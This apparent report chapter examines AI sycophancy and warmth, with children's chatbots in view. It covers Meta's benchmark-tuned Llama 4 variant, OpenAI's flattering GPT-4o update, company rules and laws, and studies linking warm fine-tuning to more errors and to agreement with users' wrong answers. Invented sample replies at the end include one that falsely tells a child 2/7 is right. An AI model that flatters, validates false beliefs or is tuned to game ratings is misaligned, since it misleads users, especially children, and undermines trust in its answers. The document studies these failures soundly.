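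Children might well reward different things from adults. Some of the nine- and ten-year-olds who rated chatbots for Dangol and Wolfe's team disliked long answers, whereas adult voters reward length most. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few hundred ratings from children could noticeably change which styles a reward model scores highly, provided that the children agreed with each other. The ratings would be much less useful for improving correctness, which children often can't judge.

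## Two chatbot releases of April 2025 and the rules written since

In April 2025, two companies released chatbots that adults preferred in tests, and both releases went badly. Meta used a specially tuned model that wasn't available to the public to reach second place on LMArena, the ranking site that grew out of Chatbot Arena. OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a model so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Neither incident was specifically about children, but companies and lawmakers have since written rules on flattery and engagement, some for minors.

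### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Maverick just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta's small print described this version as "optimized for conversationality", and that it was not the version people could download.

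LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons, with their questions, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version didn't write like that. The public version also did much worse with voters.

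| Version of Maverick | Rank on LMArena |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2nd |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th |
| Released to the public | 32nd |

Style control accounts for only three of the 30 places between the two versions. The rest could come from features the formula didn't measure, such as jokes and praise, or from differences in content, because tuning a model rarely changes only the layout of its answers. The ranks also exaggerate the gap, since many models had almost the same score.

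People noticed the emojis, but these may have won few votes by themselves, since voters on Arena rewarded a cheerful tone but not emojis. *Sentiment Control*, Arena's analysis of tone, found that neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except mildly negative. Voters probably liked expressive chatbots, which tend to use emojis.

The public version of Maverick came 32nd, but it wasn't bad at facts. It scored 49 on an index of seven standard tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, one point below GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Style affected these scores too. When Artificial Analysis began accepting "The best answer is A" as a reply to multiple-choice questions, Maverick gained a point and its smaller sibling, Scout, rose from 36 to 43. Neither LMArena nor Meta reported how often the two versions of Maverick were right on the same questions, so the incident shows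 that a tuned style can win votes, but not that it hid errors.

In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also tightened its rules. Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge points out that Meta hadn't broken any explicit rule, and The Decoder thinks that other companies probably tune their models for the ranking too. Simon Willison, an independent researcher who had been impressed by the ranking, called the score worthless to him: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

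### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model received before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

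In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several *reward signals*, which score qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the update as a whole weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also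 changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked good by itself.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the new signals together have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer's lead is

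$$0.3(1 - w) - 0.5w$$

1. With one new signal at a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.14 points.
2. With the other new signal instead, also at 0.2, the result is the same.
3. With both, $w$ is 0.4 and the lead is −0.02, so the flattering answer wins.

Someone who tested each signal separately would find nothing wrong. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights of its signals, and some of its changes weren't reward signals, so the actual interaction was certainly more complicated than this.

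### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks before the launch.

| Check | What it looked at | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
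| Trials by expert staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model | Thumbs, choices between two answers, and how much people use it | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this fault because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will get better results in the test as well as in training. The expert testers didn't rely on these ratings, but they had no measurement to support their concerns. Some worried about the model's changed tone and style without identifying it as sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

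In its explanation, OpenAI also admitted that until then it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality stop future launches, even when the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was someone's impression.

### Decoration and agreement

Both models did well with the people who tried them. Maverick's most visible habit was decorating its answers, and GPT-4o's was agreeing with the user. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy broadly enough to include both, as it covers answers that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable". It is still useful to distinguish them when a child asks a question, because only agreement depends on what the user believes.

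If a child suggests that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, a chatbot with Maverick's habits might reply with three headings and a rainbow emoji but still explain the real cause. A chatbot with GPT-4o's habits might praise the theory and so reinforce the mistake. This is a guess about the April model's behaviour, as OpenAI's two explanations contain no figures for factual errors.

Agreement is also harder to correct for than style. Style control can count an answer's headings without any knowledge of its subject. But a chatbot does nothing wrong by agreeing with a child who is right, so to detect harmful agreement, somebody has to know what the child believed and whether it was true.

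Meta's experimental version stayed on the ranking site, so it mainly harmed developers choosing a model, whereas anyone who opened ChatGPT that weekend could get the flattering GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released the update. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says they should help users rather than flatter them or always agree. It also says the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how somebody words the question. If users give their own opinion, the model can express sympathy for their reasons but shouldn't change its position to match. This rule about correctness applies directly to the sea theory. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents, uses the April update as an example of the gap between a company's rules and its models' behaviour.

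OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them, and this rule also ranks below some others. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Don't be sycophantic" and "Do not lie" at the user level, which makes them defaults that an explicit instruction can change. An operator who asks for an "encouraging" homework helper presumably hasn't given such an instruction. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts its rule against encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania at the root level, where nobody can override it. So the rule against agreeing with a user's ordinary false belief is only a default, unlike the rule against supporting a dangerous one.

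OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* covers tone under a separate heading. It describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and operators and users can adapt it. A warm answer can also be true, but warmth and truth may conflict in training, and the outcome then depends on how the company weights them.

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put safety first, encourage support from people offline, treat teenagers "like teens" and be transparent. Models should take extra care in areas including self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities and eating disorders. These principles don't address whether an answer is right, although the general rules on truth still apply to teenagers. The commitment to treat them like teens is relevant to tone, because OpenAI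 explains it partly as not being condescending, and "You think like a real scientist!" might well sound condescending to a 15-year-old.

The rules became stricter about attachment in August 2026, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if it estimates that they are under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says the chatbot shouldn't use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Read literally, the last restriction rules out "I love this question!" but allows "Amazing question!"

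For learning, the same product has a Study Mode that asks guiding questions, quizzes that let teenagers test what they know, and a reminder that appears when somebody seems to be using the chatbot to skip homework. These features could expose a pupil's mistake, but they don't help when the chatbot is wrong. OpenAI has also begun publishing tests of how its models treat under-18s, on topics such as self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. The topics don't include wrong answers or excessive praise.

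The change most relevant to correctness came on the same day but applies to all users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention new Model Spec guidance on false or unsupported premises. For example, "Why does the sky reflect the sea?" has a false premise, and a model that tries to be helpful can make an error by accepting it.

All of the under-18 rules start at age 13. An eight-year-old isn't supposed to use ChatGPT, so OpenAI has published no principles for answering a child that age.

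### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to use it more than is good for them. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them. Anthropic also wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so Claude can choose what to emphasise and say it kindly, as long as the result isn't misleading.

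Anthropic's standard of honesty is unusually strict because it excludes even white lies, such as claiming to love a present you dislike. A stock compliment, such as "Amazing question!" at the start of every answer, is arguably a white lie too, because most of the questions can't be amazing. Praising a child for something specific, such as noticing that the sky is blue over deserts, would meet the standard.

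The constitution contains little about children. Anthropic's own app is for adults, but other companies can build products for younger users on its models, and Claude is supposed to use its judgement if it seems to be talking to a minor. The rules on honesty and flattery are the same for users of any age. They concern correctness more directly than OpenAI's principles for teenagers do, because they are about what Claude asserts. Like OpenAI's Model Spec, the constitution describes intended behaviour, and only tests can show how closely a model follows it.

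### Laws on validation and praise

AB 1064, a bill California's legislature passed in 2025, would have made accuracy part of the law on children's chatbots. It covered *companion chatbots*, which simulate a continuing human relationship, for example by remembering personal details and asking about the user's feelings. A company could have offered one to a child only if the chatbot wasn't foreseeably capable of certain harms, including putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety.

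"Not foreseeably capable" is a very demanding standard, because any language model will occasionally agree with a mistake and every company knows it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, arguing that such broad restrictions could unintentionally ban minors from using these products altogether. That worry seems reasonable, at least for the accuracy clause.

Other measures leave accuracy out.

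| Measure | What it requires of companion chatbots used by minors | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1064 (vetoed in 2025) | Not to put validation ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety | Correctness and safety |
| California SB 243 (signed in 2025) | To remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Attachment |
| Washington State HB 2225 (passed in 2026) | Not to use manipulative engagement techniques, including excessive praise meant to create emotional attachment or prolong use | Attachment |

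An early draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to take steps against giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, the principle behind slot machines, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote.

Washington's bill comes closest to covering the praise in the sample answer about the sky. But "Amazing question!" would break the rule only if the praise was excessive and meant to create attachment or keep the child talking. A homework app that compliments a child once and then explains light scattering probably complies, and may not even count as a companion chatbot.

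Even AB 1064 didn't require answers to be true. Under the bill's accuracy clause, a chatbot would have had a problem if it agreed with the sea theory to please a child, but not if it came up with the theory itself, cheerfully and with a wave emoji, because there was no belief to validate. GPT-4's 50 moons in a row were an error of this second kind.

### OpenAI's models become warmer again

After the April incident, OpenAI first made its models less warm. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model was less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o and used fewer unnecessary emojis. It also reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Many users complained about losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI quickly brought it back for paying customers. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

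About a week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it was making the model warmer, with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said that these weren't flattery and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the earlier GPT-5.

Later changes went in both directions, as OpenAI records in its release notes.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
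| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational. Users can also adjust warmth and emojis in the settings |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured in tone |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | More accurate, with fewer unnecessary caveats |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer answers that are too long or full of bullet points |

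The March and May updates reduced some features that raters tend to reward, including length and lists. The teasers served only to keep users engaged. Cutting caveats is riskier. For example, GPT-4's playful museum answer about white holes was correct largely because of its caveat. Whether the new models keep such caveats depends on what OpenAI counts as unnecessary.

The separate emoji setting at least lets parents reduce emojis to suit their taste without asking for a different explanation. However, nobody seems to have checked whether the facts stay the same when the setting changes.

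OpenAI's claim about warmth and sycophancy is hard to assess because the company gave no figures for the warmer GPT-5 and didn't explain what its tests counted. If the tests didn't count "Good question" as flattery, adding it to every answer wouldn't raise the score. The tests may also have measured only whether the model agreed with users, in which case they could have missed an increase in mistakes the model made on its own. A better test would be to train copies of the same model to be warm or neutral, then ask each copy questions with known answers.

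## Training models to be warm and the errors that follow

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published a similar test in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five models to be warmer and asked each one the same questions before and after the training. Yazan and colleagues had held the facts fixed and changed only the tone, but in this test the facts could change too, and the warmer models got more of them wrong.

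### Making a model warmer

The experiment used five models, all from 2024: two sizes of Meta's Llama (8b and 70b), Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

1. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, with 3,667 answers between them. They balanced factual questions, advice, creative writing and other types.
2. GPT-4o rewrote every answer to sound warmer, with instructions to leave the facts alone.
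3. The researchers *fine-tuned* each model on the rewritten answers, which means that they continued its training on this small set. They used the version after two passes, because warmth levelled off after that.
4. The original and warm versions answered 500 general knowledge questions (from a test called TriviaQA), 500 about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 medical exam questions (MedQA) and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The medical questions were in the words of somebody asking about a relative.
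5. The models also answered versions in which the user was sad, for example, or suggested a wrong answer. With 18 versions of each question, this produced about 440,000 answers.
6. GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample, it agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time, and they agreed with each other 96% of the time.

An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the instructions GPT-4o was given for rewriting answers. It was told to make each answer sound as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". It was also told to validate feelings, offer reassurance and use "we", without adding emojis or making the answer much longer. The resulting style is closer to that of a comforting friend than to the excitable style of the sample answer about the sky.

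To check that the training had worked, the researchers used an older language model, GPT-2, to calculate how much better a text fits after a phrase like "My friend said" than after one like "The stranger said":

$$\text{warmth} = \log \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{friend})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{stranger})}$$

Human raters also found the new models warmer. One of the printed answers sounds like something a chatbot might tell a child. The question was which word can mean a musical instrument or a quarter bottle of champagne. The warm Llama-8b's answer began "That's a fun one!", gave "Flute" instead of the correct "piccolo", and included a request for more questions like it.

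### How many more errors

On plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, after allowing for differences between models and tests. The rise was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the test.

The figures in press coverage are harder to interpret because some are percentages and others are percentage points. The press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, describes warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate" and as making 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes. The University of Oxford's version (2026) correctly gives 10 to 30 percentage points. In the worst case, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 27.5 percentage points, from 76.8% to 49.3%, which made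 it 36% less accurate. Its error rate rose from 23.2% to 50.7%, so it made 119% more mistakes.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 7.4 points | The average rise in the error rate on plain questions |
| 60% | The rise relative to each test's original error rate, averaged over the four tests |
| 10 to 30 points | The rise in the worse combinations of model, test and message |
| About 40% | How much more likely warm models were to go along with a user's false belief |

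In Ibrahim and colleagues' detailed figures, which average over the four tests, only one model reached 10 points on plain questions, so 10 to 30 points is not a typical result.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User suggests a wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.25 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
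| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |

*Percentage points by which the warm version was less accurate than the original.*

Sadness had the largest effect of any context. When the user had written something like "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the average gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points. But sadness widened the gap only for both Llamas and Qwen-32b, and narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. A wider gap in three of five models is concerning, but it isn't enough to claim that warm models in general fail sad users.

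The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user was deferential, for example by admiring the model's expertise. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was about 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Only part of that gap is added sycophancy, because the warm models also made more errors when the user hadn't suggested anything. In the earlier version's analysis, the gap was 7.6 points without a suggestion and 11.0 with one, so only 3.4 points come from a greater tendency to follow the user. The 40% figure probably describes the whole gap, since the original models were wrong about 24% of the time after a false suggestion, and adding 11 points to that is a rise of a little over 40%.

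Some wrong answers were vague instead of plainly false. When asked whether the Moon landings happened, one warm model answered that there were "lots of differing opinions", while its original version confirmed that they did. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models will reject the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

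### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several further tests.

They first checked general ability. The warm models generally did about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU) and on school mathematics (GSM8K), and they refused harmful requests about as often, so the training probably hadn't just made them less capable overall. On MMLU, however, Llama-8b lost 8.6 points and GPT-4o lost two, a small drop but larger than the margin of error. Yet Llama-8b was the model whose accuracy on plain questions hardly changed, so damage of this kind doesn't seem to explain the errors.

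Answer length doesn't explain much of the effect either. The warm answers averaged 734 characters and the original ones 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most important control was a set of cold models. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a concise, neutral style and fine-tuned three of the five models on the rewritten versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Since the conversations were the same, neither the questions in them nor fine-tuning itself can explain the warm models' errors. But the instructions for the cold style also asked for clear and efficient delivery of information, which may itself improve accuracy. The cold models are therefore not equivalent to models trained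 on answers in their original tone, which the experiment didn't include.

Finally, the researchers instructed the models to be warm without fine-tuning them. This matters for homework apps, whose operators can write such an instruction in minutes. The effect was in the same direction but weaker and less consistent. In the earlier version of the paper, the instruction lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy from 82.6% to 78.5% on plain questions and from 78.8% to 69.5% when the user suggested a wrong answer. But Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.1% to 82.5%. So an instruction to be warm can reduce accuracy without fine-tuning, but it doesn't always do so.

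Two smaller gaps remain. First, the researchers left refusals out of most of the scores, and the original Llama-70b refused 633 medical questions while the warm one refused 50. If the questions the original refused were hard, the warm version was scored on a harder set. But GPT-4o's two versions refused almost equally often (40 and 35) and the warm one still did worse, so refusals can't explain all of the difference. Second, the researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten training answers with the originals. Even if they found no errors in those 50, up to about 6% of the rest could contain a changed fact.

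### Why warmth might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. The first is that people soften the truth to be kind. Language models learn from human writing, where reassurance often comes with white lies or avoided subjects, so training a model to reassure may also make it tell white lies and avoid subjects. The second is that raters reward pleasing answers. The warmth training did not use ratings, but earlier training on ratings may have taught the models to put harmony before correctness, and the warm examples may have strengthened that tendency.

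Some evidence suggests that warmth and sycophancy are linked inside a model. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal numbers move in similar directions when it is being warm and when it is being sycophantic. They then pushed the numbers along these directions while the model, a small Llama from 2023, chose between pairs of answers.

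| What they did | Sycophantic choices | Warm choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 61.5% |
| Turned sycophancy down | 46% | 26.5% |
| Turned sycophancy down and warmth up | 51.5% | 30% |
| The same, after separating the two directions | 51.5% | 43% |
| Turned warmth up | 84.5% | 66% |

Making the model less sycophantic also made it much less warm, and separating the directions recovered only part of the warmth. This fits the first explanation. The last row does not fit it, because adding warmth did not change sycophancy, though sycophancy was already at 85% and had little room to rise.

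The type of warmth may matter more than the amount. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that, in three models, researchers could increase or decrease agreement with users' errors without changing how much the models praised them, and vice versa. If so, a chatbot could open with "Amazing question!" and be no more likely to accept the sea theory. When OpenAI added "Good question" to GPT-5 and reported no rise in sycophancy, Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objected that the company hadn't explained how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. One answer would be that praise and agreement with errors can change independently, although that doesn't make the praise any more deserved. The warm answers in the *Nature* experiment contained more validation than praise, and validating a feeling can easily lead to validating the belief that came with it.

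### The control that was missing

The main reply came in October 2026. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran the comparison that the cold models couldn't provide. They fine-tuned three small models on conversations from the same public collection, once with the answers unchanged and once with warm rewrites made from the same instructions. Averaged over the three models, the results on three of the question sets that both teams used were:

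| Test | Before training | Trained on unchanged answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| MedQA | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

Training on unchanged answers did as much damage as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is a mismatch between the training data, which consisted of long, rambling chats, and the tests, which consisted of single factual questions.

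This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why the cold models, which were trained on the same sort of chats, lost little or no accuracy. There are at least two possible explanations. The cold style may have improved accuracy enough to cancel the damage from the chats, in which case the *Nature* paper overstates the harm from warmth. Or the chats may do serious damage only under the conditions of the reply, which used nearly ten times as many conversations and only models about the size of Llama-8b, the smallest in the original experiment. The reply also used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where a warm model can't give a vague answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o and Qwen-32b on the original 1,617 conversations with their answers unchanged would do much to settle the question.

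Shi and colleagues' second experiment gives their title less support. To remove the mismatch, they built a smaller training set from the same kinds of question as the tests. Warm training then did little harm to factual recall or medical knowledge, but the warm models' average score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 50% to 35%. Models trained on the same questions with a tone to suit each subject (direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support) scored 52%.

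They also question the *Nature* paper's measure of warmth. When people judged which of two answers was more empathetic, the friend-or-stranger score matched their choice only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues also used human raters, so this doesn't undo their finding that the models became warmer. But it does mean the score is a poor guide for anyone training a chatbot to be kind.

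Emotional messages are a problem for ordinary models too. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, the original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning dropped from 43% to 29%. It sometimes pointed the user to a crisis service instead of answering. The accuracy of the warm version, trained on the smaller set, dropped only from 53% to 49%.

### Warm and accurate at once

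Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a model might be made warm without becoming less accurate by rewarding both qualities during training, or by using examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026) later found, in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, that ordinary warm rewriting made two of four small models easier to persuade to give harmful answers. Examples of calm, warm replies to disagreeable users made all four models harder to persuade, and still warmer than before.

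The best evidence on current models concerns instructions. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models over five messages. Another model then judged separately whether each model had given in and whether it had responded properly to the user's feelings. Results for two of the models show the pattern.

| Model | Instruction | Gave in or flattered | Cold or dismissive |
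|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Accurate and warm | 24.9% | Under 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Accurate and warm | 8.2% | Under 1% |

An instruction to be both warm and accurate kept the models warm and removed well over half of the sycophancy. An instruction to put accuracy first removed more, so some trade-off remains. The researchers also tuned the combined instruction against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. The scores cover flattery and giving in to pressure, but not errors that a model makes without any prompting.

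Companies have run into the same trade-off. In December 2025 Anthropic tested how well its models could change course partway through older conversations that had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 did so appropriately only 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. The company attributed these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. In 2026 it reported that new training examples had halved the rate of sycophancy in relationship advice between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with improvements on other subjects. Training can evidently reduce sycophancy, but whether the trade-off has gone away depends on whether the newer model is as warm as the old one.

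### Friendly personas for children

Companies usually give children's products a friendly persona, such as a cheerful tutor or a talking animal. If warmth training makes a model less accurate, the products with the least experienced readers could be among the most affected. But nobody in these studies trained or instructed a model to talk to a child. The warm models learned from answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in the voice of a supportive friend, with instructions not to use emojis. A child's tutor might instead use short words, jokes and a lot of praise. The museum's prompts for eight-year-olds came closer to that style, but they changed only the model's instructions, not its training, and covered 12 questions.

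The questions were also harder than most that children ask. In the *Nature* paper's statistical model, warmth training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by

$$e^{0.4266} \approx 1.5$$

If the original model gets 20% of its answers wrong, this predicts that the warm one will get about 28% wrong. On easy questions, where the original gets 5% wrong, the warm one would get about 7.5% wrong, or one extra error in every 40 answers. A child who uses a homework app every day would run into these extra errors fairly often and probably wouldn't notice them.

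Children's messages might raise or lower the error rate. A child who looks up to the chatbot resembles the deferential users, for whom the gap was smallest, while a child who writes "I'm so bad at science" after a poor test result is more like the sad users.

A proper test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on three sets of answers: the originals, the same answers in simple words for an eight-year-old, and the simple answers with a cheerful persona added. The first set would show any damage from the training itself, and comparing the other two would separate the effect of cheerfulness from that of simplicity. Some of the test questions should come from a child who is upset about homework, because the two Llamas and Qwen-32b did much worse when the user was sad.

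## Pupils who tell the chatbot a wrong answer

A child doing homework often already has an answer and wants to know whether it is right. If it is wrong, the chatbot can correct it, soften the correction or agree. The warm models in the *Nature* experiment were especially prone to agreeing, but ordinary models also do it, sometimes with claims they would otherwise reject. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested models on absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. The models rejected the sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct.

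### The same question with and without a hint

*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured this in something like a homework setting. It gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, which includes school and college subjects. Each model got every question in five versions.

| Version | What the simulated student wrote first |
|---|---|
| No hint | Nothing |
| Right suggestion | "Is it…?", with the right answer |
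| Wrong suggestion | "Is it…?", with a wrong answer |
| Right comparison | "I'm thinking it's either… or…", with one right answer and one wrong |
| Wrong comparison | The same, with two wrong answers |

The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, got 68% of the questions right without a hint. Wrong hints lowered this by up to 15 percentage points, and right ones raised it by nearly as much. So a student who had the right answer could get it confirmed about 83% of the time, while one who had it wrong might get the right answer only 53% of the time. The gap is 30 points, compared with 8 for the full-sized GPT-4o. The smaller models also switched more often to an answer the student had mentioned.

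| Model | Switched to an answer the student mentioned | Switched to another answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18.8% | 2.8% |

Arvin's main worry is fairness, because such a chatbot helps pupils less when they need more help. OpenAI also sometimes used its smaller models for people without a subscription, who presumably included many pupils.

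Some of this switching could be reasonable. An unsure model might treat the student's suggestion as evidence, as people do with a teammate's guess in a quiz. But on one question, the probability GPT-4.1 nano gave to the right answer, B, fell from 64% to 1% when the student asked about C, a far larger drop than the student's suggestion justifies.

The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't show any working. Chatbots that work through a problem before answering may be harder to sway. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models and found that larger models and those trained to reason were better at resisting users' false views.

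The pupil's wording also matters. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper by the UK's AI Security Institute in which chatbots were less sycophantic if they first rephrased the user's statement as a question. It also quotes Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University: "The more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is." Arvin's suggestions were already phrased as questions, but they still influenced the answers. A pupil who wants an independent check should ask for the answer without mentioning their own.

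### Three replies to one sum

Suppose a ten-year-old writes that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7 and asks whether that's right. The child has added the tops and then the bottoms, which never works with positive fractions. If $a/b$ is no bigger than $c/d$, then

$$\frac{a}{b} \le \frac{a+c}{b+d} \le \frac{c}{d} < \frac{a}{b} + \frac{c}{d}$$

The child's method always gives a result between the two fractions, or equal to them if they are the same, but the true sum is bigger than either. Here 2/7 is about 0.29, which is less than the 1/3 the child started with.

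In the three invented replies below, bold type marks the words that carry the correction. The first reply has none.

> Yes, 2/7! 🎉 You added the tops and then the bottoms. You're so smart!

The second contains the right answer, surrounded by praise.

> Wow, amazing work! 🌟 I love how you added the tops and the bottoms! Another way is to use twelfths, **which gives 7/12**. You're becoming a real fractions star! Ready for another one?

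The third is kind and clear.

> **That's not quite right. 2/7 is less than 1/3, so it can't be 1/3 plus 1/4.** Thirds and quarters are different sizes, so we first cut both into twelfths. **1/3 is 4/12 and 1/4 is 3/12, which makes 7/12.** Adding the tops was a good idea, and it works once the pieces are the same size. What do you get for 1/2 + 1/3?

Only three of the 32 words in the second reply correct the child, and the reply never states that 2/7 is wrong. A program that searched the reply for 7/12 would mark it as correct. But "another way" suggests that the child's method is also fine, so the child could decide that the sum has two answers, or skip the twelfths and copy down 2/7.

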